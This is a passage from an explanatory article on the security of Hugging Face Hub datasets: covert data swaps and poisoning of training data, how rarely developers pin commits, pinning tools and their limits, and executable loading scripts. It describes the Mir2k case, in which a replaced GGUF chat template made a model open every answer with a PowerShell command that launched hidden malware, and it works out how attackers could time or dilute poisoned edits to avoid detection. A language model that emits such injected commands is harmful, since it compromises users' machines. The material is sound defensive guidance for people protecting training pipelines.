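Few of these downloads would lead to a model that anyone uses. Many would come from automated tests, students trying out the library, or the same person rerunning a program. If 1 in 100 led to a model in real use, a two-day swap with 5% of downloads pinned would affect 19 models. The 1 in 100 figure is a guess, and the attacker wouldn't know in advance whose models would be affected.

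A user who read 100 random rows during the swap would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one altered row (1 − 0.995^100). If the dataset had 5 million rows and the attacker still changed 250, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. The user would also have to recognise the row as malicious, which could be difficult if it looked like an ordinary wrong answer. A user who read the dataset after the attacker restored the files would find no altered rows.

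### Has anyone done it?

There appears to be no confirmed case of someone maliciously swapping the contents of a training dataset on the Hub. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning. In Conceptual Captions they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They examined a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found none that looked malicious.

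This is only weak evidence that swaps don't happen. No one seems to have looked for them by comparing old and new versions of datasets across the Hub. Someone whose model behaved strangely would have to suspect the data, then work out that it had been different when they downloaded it.

Attackers have also used a public dataset on Hugging Face to store malicious Android apps, which they claimed would protect people's phones, according to the security company Bitdefender. When Bitdefender investigated, the repository was about 29 days old and had more than 6,000 commits, with a new version of the malware roughly every 15 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign*. The campaign shows that an attacker can keep making malicious commits to a public dataset for weeks, although it wasn't a data swap, since the victims were installing an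 app and weren't looking for training data.

The nearest known case to a swap involves a model rather than a dataset. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reports on a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the Hub by the security project malspark. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. One account, Mir2k, had planted a program in its files and activated it later.

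Mir2k's two models were in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on a personal computer. The attacker had added a Windows program after the model's weights, where a GGUF file normally ends. The program could steal passwords and give the attacker remote control of the computer, but it did nothing by itself because the software that runs the model ignores anything after the weights.

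A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small piece of code that arranges the user's messages for the model. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created its repositories on 22 November and uploaded the two models with clean templates, then replaced both templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if a user copied it into PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool.

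Anyone who checked only the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong, and a user who pinned the first version wouldn't have received the new template. In these respects the case closely resembles a data swap. But the hidden program was in the files from the start, so a careful scan could have found it before the update, whereas the first version in a data swap can be entirely clean.

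The two models had 1,946 downloads in total by 27 November, including some from before the update. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but people who had already downloaded the files still had them. One of the other account's malicious files was still available that day from Ollama, a separate service for downloading models.

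## Do the people who use hub datasets pin a commit?

The harm from a data swap depends heavily on how many users pin an exact commit, and the best measurement so far suggests very few do.

### The Silent Injection study

The measurement comes from Luke Hinds, founder of the security company Red Dot Rocket, and Fabian Kammel, an independent security researcher. Among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub, they found 1,668 that use Hugging Face's libraries, from about 1,100 organisations. They then searched the code automatically, without running it, for calls that download from the Hub.

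Hinds and Kammel count a call as safe only if it gives a commit hash. A call with no revision is unsafe, and so is one that names a branch such as "main" or a tag such as "v1.0.0". They apply the same rule to calls that load a model, a dataset, a single file or a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for a model). Their ratings of whole repositories were:

| Rating | Repositories | Share |
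|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,618 | 97.0% |
| Partially safe | 48 | 2.9% |
| Safe | 2 | 0.1% |

The study's headline figure is that 99% of repositories have the problem. That figure must include the partially safe ones, which would make it 1,666 of 1,668, or 99.9%. The researchers also counted 15,320 vulnerable files, about nine per repository.

The researchers don't define "partially safe". It most likely describes a repository with both safe and unsafe calls, since they treat even a tag as fully unsafe. If so, only 50 of the 1,668 repositories (3%) contained any pinned call, 48 of them partially safe and two fully safe. This is much stronger evidence that pinning is rare than the number of fully safe repositories alone, because a repository can pin many of its calls without being fully safe. For example, if every repository had ten calls and developers pinned each one with a probability of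 50%, only about one repository in a thousand would be fully safe, but almost all would contain a mixture.

The result is harder to apply to datasets because the published figures don't separate `load_dataset` calls from model calls. A repository that loads a language model by name and never loads a dataset would count as unsafe. Hinds and Kammel also mostly discuss attackers who replace a model. Their scanner is public, so someone could count the dataset calls separately. Those calls probably aren't pinned much more often, because people who leave out the revision for a model have no obvious reason to include it for a dataset.

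The study also measured public code, not training runs. Many of the 15,320 files are probably examples, tests and tutorials, where the newest version is good enough. A company that trains from its own stored copy of a dataset may be well protected without a commit hash. A scan of public repositories also wouldn't include the company's private code, but people often start private projects by copying public examples, so private code may not pin either. The study shows that the programmers behind popular public projects rarely pin, but it doesn't show that 97% of models are exposed to a data swap.

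Hinds and Kammel give no date for the study. They advise readers to install Bandit, a Python code checker to which they had added a test for unpinned downloads. PyCQA (2025), the group that maintains Bandit, released the first version with this test on 3 July 2025. The current version of the write-up therefore probably dates from that month or later, although the scan could be older. No one seems to have repeated the scan since, so it's unclear whether the new test has changed developers' habits.

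### A warning for unpinned downloads

Bandit looks for common security problems in Python code. It came out of OpenStack, an open-source cloud-computing project, and it has separate tests for different kinds of mistake. The test for unpinned downloads has the code B615. Bandit's *B615* gives these warnings a severity of "medium" and a confidence of "high". For the film-review dataset, the results would be:

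| What the code requests | Does B615 warn? |
|---|---|
| `load_dataset("org/reviews")` | Yes |
| The same call with `revision="main"` | Yes |
| The same call with `revision="v1.0"` | Yes |
| A whole repository at `refs/pr/1`, the branch of a pull request | Yes |
| `load_dataset` with a full commit hash | No |

The third row may surprise developers, since a version number is usually precise enough for an ordinary Python package. B615 rejects both tags and branches because an attacker could replace the files and keep the existing name. A test that accepted tags would miss any swap in which the attacker also moved the tag.

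B615 has some large blind spots, which follow from how Bandit works. According to PyCQA's *Bandit*, the tool turns each Python file into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the code, and runs its tests on the parts of the tree. It doesn't run the program, so it can't know a value that the program will only read later. Training code often contains a line such as

`load_dataset(config.dataset_name, revision=config.revision)`

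where both values come from a separate settings file. The revision could be a commit hash, "main" or nothing at all. Whether B615 warns about this line or accepts it, the answer will be wrong for some of the people who use the code.

The user of a training tool may not write any Python. They list their datasets in a YAML file, and the tool calls `load_dataset`. Bandit could then report no problems in the user's project even if every listed dataset is unpinned. Serious training runs often work this way, so B615 is probably most useful for short scripts and for the developers of the tools.

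B615 can also miss downloads that don't go through Hugging Face's own functions. One example is in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst*, part of version 0.2.1 of NeMo RL, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The code fetches conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset with a general-purpose web request to an address containing `resolve/main`, so it receives whatever file is on "main" at the time. The file's name includes the date 12 April 2023, which makes it look like a fixed version, but the dataset's owner could upload different data under the same name.

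The same NVIDIA function sets a default random seed, 42, and a default ratio for splitting the data, 0.95. The developers evidently wanted different users to get the same split, but they didn't fix the data that the function splits. The function skips the download if a file of that name is already on the disk, so a machine keeps the first copy it downloads. NVIDIA could pin the data just by replacing "main" in the address with a commit hash.

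### What do training tools allow?

Anyone who writes their own Python script can pin a dataset by adding one argument to `load_dataset`. People who use a ready-made training tool can pin one only if the tool has a setting for the revision, and some popular tools don't.

TRL is Hugging Face's library for the later stages of training a language model, which use instruction and preference datasets. Its ready-made scripts share a set of options for choosing the data. In version 1.12.0, Hugging Face's *Scripts Utilities* lists options for the dataset's name, configuration, training split and test split, and for streaming, but none for its revision. Users can also combine several datasets in a mixture. Each entry can specify a path, a configuration, a folder, particular files, a split, columns and a fraction, but not a revision. Hugging Face says the entry matches the signature of `load_dataset`,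 which isn't quite right, because `load_dataset` accepts a revision.

The example in the TRL documentation loads the dataset `trl-lib/tldr` by name, without pinning a commit, and the printed output shows 116,722 rows. A reader who later got a different number might notice that the dataset had changed, but the number would stay the same if someone replaced rows without changing how many there were.

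TRL users can still pin a commit by writing their own script, or by downloading the commit first and giving TRL the path to the local folder instead of the dataset's name. Both workarounds are quick, but users have to know about the problem to use them.

When a user sets the fractions of a mixture in TRL, a change to one unpinned dataset can also change how many rows come from the others. Suppose a user asks for half the mixture to come from `org/reviews`, which has 10,000 rows, and half from a dataset with 40,000. TRL makes the mixture as large as it can without repeating any rows, and takes rows from the start of each dataset, so it uses the first 10,000 rows of each. If the owner of `org/reviews` then deletes 2,000 rows, TRL takes only the first 8,000 of each, so the mixture also loses 2,000 rows of the second dataset, although nobody has edited it. An attacker could also put altered rows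 at the top of a dataset, where TRL would include them even if a user wanted only a small fraction.

Axolotl, another widely used tool for fine-tuning, handles revisions better. A user describes the whole training run in a YAML file, and according to Axolotl's *Config Reference*, each fine-tuning dataset can have a `revision`. The setting is available for instruction data, for preference data and for data that labels each step of an answer. It is also available for the datasets that the user tests the model on. An entry for the film reviews could look like this:

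```yaml
datasets:
  - path: org/reviews
    revision: 7b21e9...   # the full 40-character hash
```

The `revision` setting is optional, and Axolotl uses the latest version if the user leaves it out. The setting accepts "a commit hash, tag, or branch name", but its explanation doesn't mention that only a commit hash is fixed. Axolotl's entry type for pretraining data, the large amounts of text from which a model first learns, has no `revision` setting. The list that holds these entries also accepts the entry type for instruction data, which does have the setting, so a user may still be able to pin pretraining data that way.

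Axolotl also tries to save the prepared data so that later runs start faster. This could pin a dataset by accident. If Axolotl looks up the saved copy using only the user's settings, someone who gave no revision would keep training on the old data after the dataset was edited, much like users of the `datasets` library before version 2.16.0.

Some other tools have a place for a revision but don't encourage people to use it well. Open Instruct is the training code of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation. The example in its *dataset transformation* mixes and filters a dataset for fine-tuning, and sets the tokenizer's revision to "main". Readers who copy the example might think they have chosen a version, but "main" is the default. In the training platform Oumi, the options for a dataset include its name, path, subset and split, and a collection of extra arguments.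 Users could presumably pass a revision through the extra arguments, but they would have to think of it themselves.

These tools differ a lot in how easy they make pinning. This probably affects whether people pin more than any general advice does, because a published training recipe is usually a settings file for a particular tool. An Axolotl recipe can include a commit hash that applies to everyone who reuses it. A TRL settings file can't, so people who reuse it get a pinned dataset only if they download the data separately.

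### Why did a benchmark start pinning?

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) shows that pinning can work across many datasets. It tests how well models produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A search engine might use them to find similar documents. Each of MTEB's many tasks has its own dataset on the Hub, and MTEB records a commit hash for each dataset.

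Lightrun's *Add revision to datasets* reproduces the discussion that led to this. One of the developers proposed adding a hash to the description of each task. The example was a news recommendation task that uses the dataset `mteb/mind_small`, with a hash beginning 75937953179. MTEB would pass the hash to `load_dataset` and record it in the results file, so that anyone reading a model's score later could see which version of the dataset was used.

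A maintainer pointed out that without these hashes, MTEB would always download the latest data, so its tests would have no fixed version. The maintainer also argued that users wouldn't need to track dozens of hashes. The hashes are part of MTEB's code, which is kept in Git, so one version of the code identifies the version of every dataset. If the developers move a task to newer data, the change appears in the code's Git history.

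A benchmark has a stronger reason to pin than most training projects do, because its scores are only useful for comparison. If the owner of a test dataset removes 50 difficult questions in June, a model tested in July may score higher than one tested in May without being any better. This affects everyone who uses the benchmark, and its developers will hear about it. Training on slightly changed data may only produce a slightly different model, and a small change in the data is easy to miss because training runs also vary for other reasons, such as the random order of the examples.

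The work of pinning is also easier to share in a benchmark. MTEB's developers look up each hash once for everyone who runs the benchmark. People who train models tend to choose their own mixture of datasets, so each of them has to find and update their own hashes.

MTEB pinned commits mostly to keep results comparable, and security doesn't seem to have been the main concern. The dataset in the example belongs to MTEB's own organisation on the Hub, so the developers were pinning a dataset they could edit themselves. Still, the hashes would protect users if somebody stole a developer's access token and replaced a test dataset. Training projects could get the same protection by pinning datasets the same way and keeping the hashes in their published recipes.

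One benchmark doesn't prove that people pin datasets more often for evaluation than for training, and many test scripts probably load their data by name alone. But Easy2Hard-Bench describes a plan to list the commits of older versions, and it is also a collection of test problems, so it fits the same explanation.

### Why do people leave the revision out?

No one appears to have surveyed users of hub datasets about this, so their reasons for not pinning a commit have to be inferred from how the software works and what they see when they use it. The most important reason is probably that `load_dataset("org/reviews")` works without a `revision` argument, so a user can go for years without learning that the argument exists.

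Examples in documentation reinforce the default. In an older introduction to the `datasets` library, Hugging Face advertises "one-line dataloaders" for public datasets and loads SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions) and CIFAR-100 (small images) by name alone. Further down, under "Disclaimers", it asks users "for security reasons" to pin the revision of the repositories they use. Many people probably copied the code at the top without reading the disclaimers, and Hugging Face could have improved this by putting a commit hash in its examples.

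Hugging Face gave that advice because datasets could run Python code on users' machines, and it also asked people to read a dataset's script before running it. The library no longer runs loading scripts, but the advice is still good because an attacker can replace the answers in an instruction dataset without a script. Some users may reasonably think, though, that they no longer have a reason to pin.

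Other people leave out the revision to get corrections automatically. The latest version is usually the better choice for exploring a dataset or writing a tutorial. The argument for it is weaker in a long series of experiments, where a correction halfway through makes the earlier and later results hard to compare. In that case it's better to choose when to take the correction and rerun whatever it affects.

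Updating a pinned dataset also takes work. The user has to notice a new version, decide whether they want it, find its hash and paste it into their code. They have to do this for each dataset in a mixture. Programmers face the same problem with software packages, but they have tools to help. For example, ecosyste.ms' *build(deps-dev): bump bandit from 1.8.3 to 1.8.6* (2025) records an update to a small Python library. Four days after PyCQA released the version of Bandit with B615, a bot called Dependabot proposed that the library switch to it. The bot supplied the release notes and a list of commits, and made the necessary edits to three lines. The project accepted the update 15 days later.

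Nothing comparable seems to be in common use for datasets. A bot could easily look up the latest hash, but helping the user decide whether to accept it would be harder. A software release usually comes with notes, and a programmer can read the changed lines of code, whereas a dataset's history may not even show which rows changed. Users who accepted updates without checking them would receive swapped data only slightly later than people who had never pinned.

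The benefits of pinning are also hard to see. There is no confirmed case of a malicious swap, so few users know anyone harmed by one. It's reasonable for a student who fine-tunes a small model over a weekend not to worry about the risk. A company that retrains a product on the same ten datasets every week has much more to lose, and pinning would add little to its work.

Users who don't want to deal with hashes every day can follow "main" while they explore a dataset, then pin a commit before an important training run. They should take the commit hash from their cache, because "main" may have changed since they downloaded the data they examined.

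## What does a pinned commit guarantee, and what does it not?

A user who pins a commit requests one recorded state of the repository, and nobody can change the files in that state without changing its hash. Pinning therefore protects the user from later edits, including replaced data. It doesn't guarantee that the files will stay available or that they were good to begin with, and the software that reads them can still change.

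### From one row to the commit hash

Suppose a tiny version of `org/reviews` has two files, README.md and train.csv, and train.csv contains this:

```
text,label
Loved every minute,positive
Far too long,negative
```

The owner changes the last label to "positive" and commits the edit. With invented, shortened hashes, the change passes up to the commit like this:

| What Git hashes | Before | After |
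|---|---|---|
| README.md | b2d3 | b2d3 |
| train.csv | 4e1a | 9c07 |
| The folder listing, with the names and hashes of both files | 61f0 | d85e |
| The commit, with the listing's hash, the parent's hash, the author, the date and the message | a17c | e40c |

If the owner changes the label back the next day, train.csv and the folder listing return to 4e1a and 61f0, but the commit gets a third hash because its parent and date are different. So two commits may contain the same files even if their hashes differ, although commits with the same hash do contain the same files. After a weekend swap, "main" would have a new commit hash even with the original data restored, so a user would have to compare the hashes of the folder listings to find out whether the files are the same.

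The README is part of the listing, so a pin also fixes the dataset configuration. If the owner later makes a different configuration the default, a user with a pinned commit still gets the old default.

Git handles large files badly, so the Hub stores them separately. For each large file, the Git history contains only a pointer, a three-line text file that gives the real file's SHA-256 hash and size. This arrangement comes from Git LFS, an extension to Git.

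Hugging Face's *Storage limits* shows how a pointer changed in April 2024, when somebody renamed parts of a model in a 440 MB file. The SHA-256 hash in the pointer changed from one beginning 68d45e to one beginning 0bb7a1. The size stayed at 440,449,768 bytes, so checking only the size would have missed the edit. Git's own hash of the pointer also changed, from a090ee7 to e79c80e, and this changed the commit hash in the same way as editing the label did.

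### Does it matter that Git uses SHA-1?

Git normally calculates its own hashes with SHA-1, which cryptographers no longer consider secure. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI made two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they had to create both files themselves. An attacker who wanted to replace someone else's published file would have to find a second file that matched its existing hash, which is much harder. No practical method for doing this is publicly known.

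SHA-1 collisions are a minor worry for people who use datasets, because an owner who wants to deceive them has much easier ways to do it. A dishonest owner could in principle prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same SHA-1 hash, but Git now detects the known kinds of collision, and SHA-256 also protects the large files. Both files would also need blocks of random-looking data, which would be conspicuous in a CSV file.

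### Who checks the hash?

A hash protects a user only if a program compares it with the files. When somebody copies a repository with Git, Git recalculates the hashes of the objects it receives, and Git LFS checks each large file against the SHA-256 hash in its pointer.

Hugging Face's download client requests a file at a given commit and receives an identifier with it, which it uses to name the cached copy. It checks that the download has the expected size, but it can't recalculate the commit hash because, unlike Git, it doesn't download the commit and the folder listing. A user who passes a commit hash to `load_dataset` therefore relies on the Hub's servers to return the right files.

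This makes little difference against a dishonest dataset owner, who doesn't control the servers. It could matter if somebody broke into the Hub, as an intruder did in July 2026. A cautious user can calculate a large file's SHA-256 hash on their own machine and compare it with the hash in a pointer they saved earlier.

### A pin can fix bad data

A pin fixes whatever was in the repository when the user pinned it. If someone alters the rows in `org/reviews` for a weekend and restores them on Monday, a user who pinned the dataset on Saturday will keep loading the altered rows for as long as they use that hash, while a user who never pinned it will get the originals back on Monday.

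A user can also pin an unfinished upload. According to Hugging Face, its upload tools automatically split a large folder into several commits. *Commit History* lists a pull request in which Skylion007 converted a dataset to a new format. Two commits added the first and second parts of the data, a third deleted the old format, and a fourth deleted the loading script. Somebody who pinned the first commit would have had only the first part of the new data, alongside the old files. Few people load a dataset from an unfinished pull request, but an owner who uploads straight to "main" can leave a similar incomplete commit there.

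Pinning a commit that has been on "main" for a few weeks is safer than pinning one from the last hour, because other people have had time to notice a problem. For many datasets, though, nobody may be looking.

The pin also doesn't cover files outside the repository, such as linked images. Hugging Face's *Loading a Dataset* explains that in an early version of the `datasets` library, the loading script for SQuAD downloaded the questions from their original web address. A commit hash would have fixed that address but not the questions. For such datasets, the user needs a hash or a copy of each outside file.

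### When the commit disappears

If the owner deletes the repository, the hash is of no use to anyone who doesn't already have the files. The owner can also keep the repository and remove its history.

Hugging Face's Python library has a function for this, `super_squash_history`, which replaces all the commits on a branch with a single new commit. It works on "main" unless the owner names another branch. If `org/reviews` had 40 commits, it would have one afterwards, with the same files and a new hash. Hugging Face warns that nobody can retrieve the old history. A program that requested one of the 40 old hashes would presumably stop with a `RevisionNotFoundError`.

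Owners have honest reasons to squash. Hugging Face finds that the Hub becomes less pleasant to use after a few thousand commits, and it recommends squashing as a fresh start. Squashing also frees the storage used by old versions of large files. Keeping every version of a large dataset can get expensive, since an extra 20 TB of public storage costs $240 a month on a paid plan.

An owner can also delete a single large file from storage. The file's pointer stays in the history, so the commit still exists with a valid hash. But according to Hugging Face, checking out a branch or tag that contains the pointer will normally fail.

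Some of the old data may survive a squash. A pull request keeps its own commits, which can include files the owner has since removed from "main", until somebody deletes the pull request's reference. In *Unable to free up storage*, a dataset owner saw no change in their storage use after squashing "main", and suspected that the branch with the Parquet export still referred to the old files. In *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, somebody who appears to work for Hugging Face describes squashing as a way to reduce the number of commits, not to delete uploaded data. The current documentation, however, warns that squashing removes the history of large files too. A user who has lost a pinned commit could look in the pull requests and the Parquet branch, but can't count on finding it.

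Files can also go missing by accident, and a pin can't help with that. *github issues*, a copy of the bug reports for the `datasets` library, includes one from November 2025 about FineWeb-HQ, a collection of web text. Some of its files loaded normally, but others sometimes failed. The developers traced the failures to a problem that occurred when they moved the repository from Git LFS to Xet, the Hub's newer storage system, and they repaired it.

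It's much better to get an error than to receive different data without knowing. But a user with a deadline may delete the `revision` argument to make the program work again, and they will then receive whatever is on "main". An attacker with write access could squash the history after swapping the data to cause this. So a user whose pinned commit has disappeared should treat the current version as a new dataset, and compare it with their cached copy if they still have one.

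### Corrections and withdrawn data

Pinning a commit blocks later corrections as well as malicious changes. In December 2025, a user reported that some Word documents in OpenAI's GDPval dataset were corrupted and caused an error in Microsoft Word. If OpenAI uploads repaired files, anyone who has pinned the earlier commit will keep getting the broken ones until they change the hash.

Personal data is a harder case. Suppose 30 of the film reviews contain their authors' home addresses, and the owner deletes those rows in a new commit. The addresses disappear from "main" but remain in the earlier commits, where anyone with an old hash can request them. To remove them completely, the owner has to delete the old data file from storage or squash the history, and either step breaks the pins of everyone who used an earlier version.

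If a hub kept every version available so that pins always worked, it would also keep every leaked address available, and there doesn't seem to be a good way around this. The Stack's terms require users to move to newer versions, which deals with the copies people already have but depends on their cooperation. For datasets with personal data, permanent reproducibility is probably the wrong goal, and users should expect to update their pins when the owner removes something.

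### The same commit can load differently

The commit hash identifies the files, but a training program uses the table that the `datasets` library builds from them. In July 2025 a user reported that `load_dataset` in version 4.0.0 returned different audio samples than earlier versions did, which broke automated tests that expected the old samples. Version 4.0.0 switched to a new audio decoder, TorchCodec, and this is the likely cause, because two decoders can turn the same compressed recording into slightly different numbers.

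Version 4 also returns a different kind of object for each recording. According to *How to access path to audio recording in datasets 4.0?*, users get a decoder and shouldn't expect it to include the path of the audio file. Code that needs the path will stop with an error, whereas training a model on slightly different numbers won't produce one.

The rows a user gets from a pinned commit also depend on their loading settings. According to Hugging Face, the library makes each line of a plain text file a row by default, but users can choose one row per paragraph or per document instead. Two people could therefore load the same commit and get 10,000 rows and 300 rows. A training recipe that gives the commit hash but omits this setting doesn't fully identify the data.

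Version 4.0.0 of the library stopped supporting loading scripts. *Cannot load Conll2003* shows the relevant code, which looks for a Python file named after the dataset, in this case `conll2003.py`, and stops with an error if it finds one. The user in that example hadn't given a revision, but the library almost certainly checks whichever commit the user requests. If so, a pin to an old commit that contains a script will fail under version 4, even if the owner has since deleted the script from "main".

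In Skylion007's pull request, for example, every commit from before the script was deleted would presumably fail. A user who pinned one of these commits can switch to one without the script, after checking that the data is the same. They can also install version 3.6.0 of the library, which still runs scripts, and accept the risk of running somebody else's code. For CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, a reply recommends a copy without a script at `lhoestq/conll2003`. The copy is a separate repository, so the old hash doesn't work there and the user has to choose a new one.

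In the same code, pinned and unpinned calls differ slightly in how they use the Parquet export. If a user gives no revision or writes `revision="main"`, the library can take information about the dataset from the export, probably including the column types and split sizes. For any other revision, the library skips this information. That makes sense because the Hub creates the export from `main`, so it may not match an older commit.

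The library compares names, so it also skips the export when the user gives the full hash of the newest commit on "main". This usually should make no difference to the rows. But if a column changes type after somebody adds a hash to their code, the cause may be this rule rather than a change to the data.

**Old software.** A user can avoid such differences by keeping the same version of the library, but the library still has to communicate with the Hub. In *Long-term reproducibility for `load_dataset`?*, the user whose spam dataset stopped loading after ten months asked whether pinning it could have prevented the problem. It would not have, because the old download client was incompatible with changes on the Hub. When the Hub is unreachable, the library may load the newest cached copy even when given a valid hash, as in the earlier example with Monday's and Friday's data.

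### Local copies and checksums

A local mirror, meaning a complete copy of the files that the user controls, solves the problem of availability. The download client can make one from a pinned commit:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

snapshot_download(
    "org/reviews",
    repo_type="dataset",
    revision="...",            # the full 40-character hash
    local_dir="reviews-copy",
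)
```

The program then loads the folder `reviews-copy` instead of the dataset's name on the Hub, so it keeps working if the owner squashes the history or the Hub has a fault. On 18 July 2025, for instance, people couldn't load several widely used datasets, including Europarl and FineWeb, because the Hub was rejecting the library's requests as invalid. One user found that installing the newest software didn't help. The developers closed the report less than three hours later, but anyone loading the data from a local folder could have carried on working.

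Baseten, a company that runs AI models for its customers, recommends much the same for models. Its *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security* suggests copying a model to a private Hugging Face repository or a storage service such as Amazon S3, and notes that this also protects users if somebody moves or deletes the original. For datasets, the main cost is storage. A free Hugging Face account includes 100 GB of private storage, and on paid plans, prices for storage beyond the included amount start at $18 per terabyte a month. Somebody also has to update the mirror when people withdraw their data.

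A mirror of the original files doesn't protect against a new version of the library that reads them differently. For that, a user can save the finished table with the library's `save_to_disk` function and reload it with `load_from_disk`. Or they can calculate a checksum of the rows after loading and record it with their results. For a dataset of text and numbers, a few lines are enough:

```python
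import hashlib, json

h = hashlib.sha256()
for row in dataset:
    h.update(json.dumps(row, sort_keys=True).encode() + b"\n")
print(h.hexdigest())
```

The result changes if anyone edits a row, the rows come in a different order, or the library starts returning different values. The library also gives each dataset a "fingerprint", but this isn't a reliable substitute. One example in *github issues* sets the fingerprint to "dummy_fp" while adding a column, and the library accepts it.

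These methods cover different problems:

| Problem | Pinned commit | Local copy of the files | Checksum of the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits "main" | The user still gets the old files | The user still gets the old files | Reveals the change |
| The owner deletes the repository or squashes its history | The program stops | No effect | Can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is right |
| A new library version reads the files differently | No protection | No protection | Reveals the change |
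| A colleague edits the local copy by mistake | Doesn't apply | No protection | Reveals the change |

None of them helps if the data was already poisoned when the user chose it.

A checksum can't distinguish a correction from an attack. In *Dataset_infos.json getting cached?*, the owner of a Microsoft dataset corrected a JSON file, regenerated the metadata and uploaded both, but then couldn't download the dataset because of a checksum failure. The title suggests that the library was still using an old copy of the metadata. People who see many false alarms like this may turn the check off, so updating the recorded value after a legitimate change should be easy.

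For a small experiment, a commit hash and a note of the library version are probably enough. A company that retrains a product every week would benefit from all three methods, since the mirror would let it keep training when the Hub is down and the checksum would detect errors in its copy.

### How to move a pin

Baseten's advice for models is to change the revision only after looking at what changed. For a dataset, that takes a little more work, because the user has to compare the tables themselves. A reasonable procedure is:

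1. Find the full hash of the newest commit on "main", and check that the pinned commit is still in the branch's history. If it has gone, somebody has rewritten the history, and the user should find out why before going further.

2. Read the messages of all the commits in between, and list the files that changed. Check the README for edits to the dataset configuration.

3. Load both commits with the same version of the library and the same settings, so that any difference comes from the data:

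```python
old = load_dataset("org/reviews", revision=OLD_HASH, split="train")
new = load_dataset("org/reviews", revision=NEW_HASH, split="train")
```

4. Count the rows that somebody added, removed or edited, and compare the counts with the commit messages. If the dataset has no column of identifiers, the user can match rows by their text.

5. Read the changed rows, or a random sample if there are too many.

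6. Put the new hash in the code, together with the new checksum, the library version and a sentence about why the data changed. It helps to do this in a commit of its own, so that a colleague can undo it easily.

Suppose the owner of `org/reviews` commits an update with the message "remove 50 duplicates". If the comparison shows that 50 rows were removed and nothing else changed, the user can check those rows and move the pin. If it also shows that 12 reviews have different labels, the message is incomplete. The owner may have forgotten to mention a correction, but the user should ask, and can keep using the old hash until the owner answers.

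The comparison also makes poisoned rows much easier to find. In the earlier example, a user who read 100 random rows had only about a 39% chance of seeing one of the 250 altered ones. If the attacker hides the same 250 rows in an update that changes 1,000, a quarter of the changed rows are malicious. A user who reads 10 of the changed rows at random then has about a 94% chance of seeing at least one malicious row (1 − 0.75^10).

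An attacker could respond with a much larger update, such as one that changes the punctuation in 20,000 rows. The user's chance of finding a malicious row by reading 100 of the changed rows would then fall to about 72%. They could improve their chances by ignoring punctuation changes and reading only rows whose words had changed. They could also decline the update if they can't explain why somebody edited so many rows.

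## Why did datasets carry executable loading scripts, and why were they removed?

Before version 4.0.0 of the `datasets` library, a dataset repository could contain a loading script, a Python file that the library downloaded and ran to build the dataset. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* once presented this as the normal way to load a dataset, and mentioned that repositories without a script also worked. Scripts solved real problems for publishers, but they also meant that someone who only wanted a table of film reviews could end up running code written by a stranger.

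### What were the scripts for?

Publishers often kept their data on their own websites, in whatever format suited the original project. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* recommends a script for file formats the library can't read and data that needs complicated preparation. The script could use files in the repository or download them from any website.

The reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, for example, has JSON files containing articles, which contain paragraphs, which contain questions, which contain answers. Its loading script downloaded these files from the project's website and turned them into a flat table with one row per question, copying the article's title and the paragraph into each row.

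SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, used its script to define a configuration for each test, with its own web address, columns and set of labels. Users chose a configuration by name.

Scripts also helped publishers who couldn't put all their data on the Hub. In *Dataset Viewer for dataset with downloadable data*, the publisher of PeerQA, a dataset of questions about scientific papers, describes a script that downloads a ZIP file from a university's server and processes it on the user's machine.

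For the film reviews, a script called `reviews.py` might have looked like this:

```python
import csv
import datasets

class Reviews(datasets.GeneratorBasedBuilder):

    def _info(self):
        return datasets.DatasetInfo(features=datasets.Features({
            "text": datasets.Value("string"),
            "label": datasets.Value("string"),
        }))

    def _split_generators(self, dl_manager):
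        folder = dl_manager.download_and_extract("reviews.zip")
        return [datasets.SplitGenerator(
            name=datasets.Split.TRAIN,
            gen_kwargs={"filepath": folder + "/train.csv"},
        )]

    def _generate_examples(self, filepath):
        with open(filepath) as f:
            for i, row in enumerate(csv.DictReader(f)):
                yield i, {"text": row["text"], "label": row["label"]}
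```

The first function gives the names and types of the columns. The second fetches the files and assigns them to splits, and the third reads a file and produces one row at a time. The library can read CSV files by itself, so a dataset this simple wouldn't need a script, but scripts for more complicated datasets had the same parts.

### When did the code run?

Hugging Face's library began as a modified copy of Google's TensorFlow Datasets, which includes its loading scripts in the library. Hugging Face instead had its library download each script when a user asked for the dataset. This let people publish datasets without waiting for a new release of the library, but it also meant their code could reach users without review by the library's developers.

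When a user ran `load_dataset("org/reviews")`, the library went through roughly these steps:

1. It looked in the repository for a Python file with the repository's name, `reviews.py`, and downloaded it.
2. It imported the file. Python runs any line outside a function or class as soon as it imports a file.
3. It created a builder from the class `Reviews`, which ran the class's set-up code and `_info`.
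4. It ran `_split_generators` to get the data files.
5. It ran `_generate_examples` to produce the rows, sometimes in several processes at once.

An attacker could add code at any step after the first. Code in the second or third step ran before the library had downloaded any data, so it could run even if the user never downloaded the dataset. Listing the names of a dataset's configurations could also run the script, because the publisher had defined them in it.

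The script ran inside the user's program, with the user's permissions. Nothing restricted it to preparing data, so it could also read the user's access tokens and files, send them over the internet and start other programs.

### A program that could change between two runs

Suppose a user read `reviews.py` on Monday and found only the code above. If the owner, or someone with the owner's access token, replaced the file on Wednesday, an unpinned call on Friday would run the new program. A malicious script can copy passwords within seconds, whereas poisoned data does harm only if somebody trains a model on it and the model learns the wrong thing.

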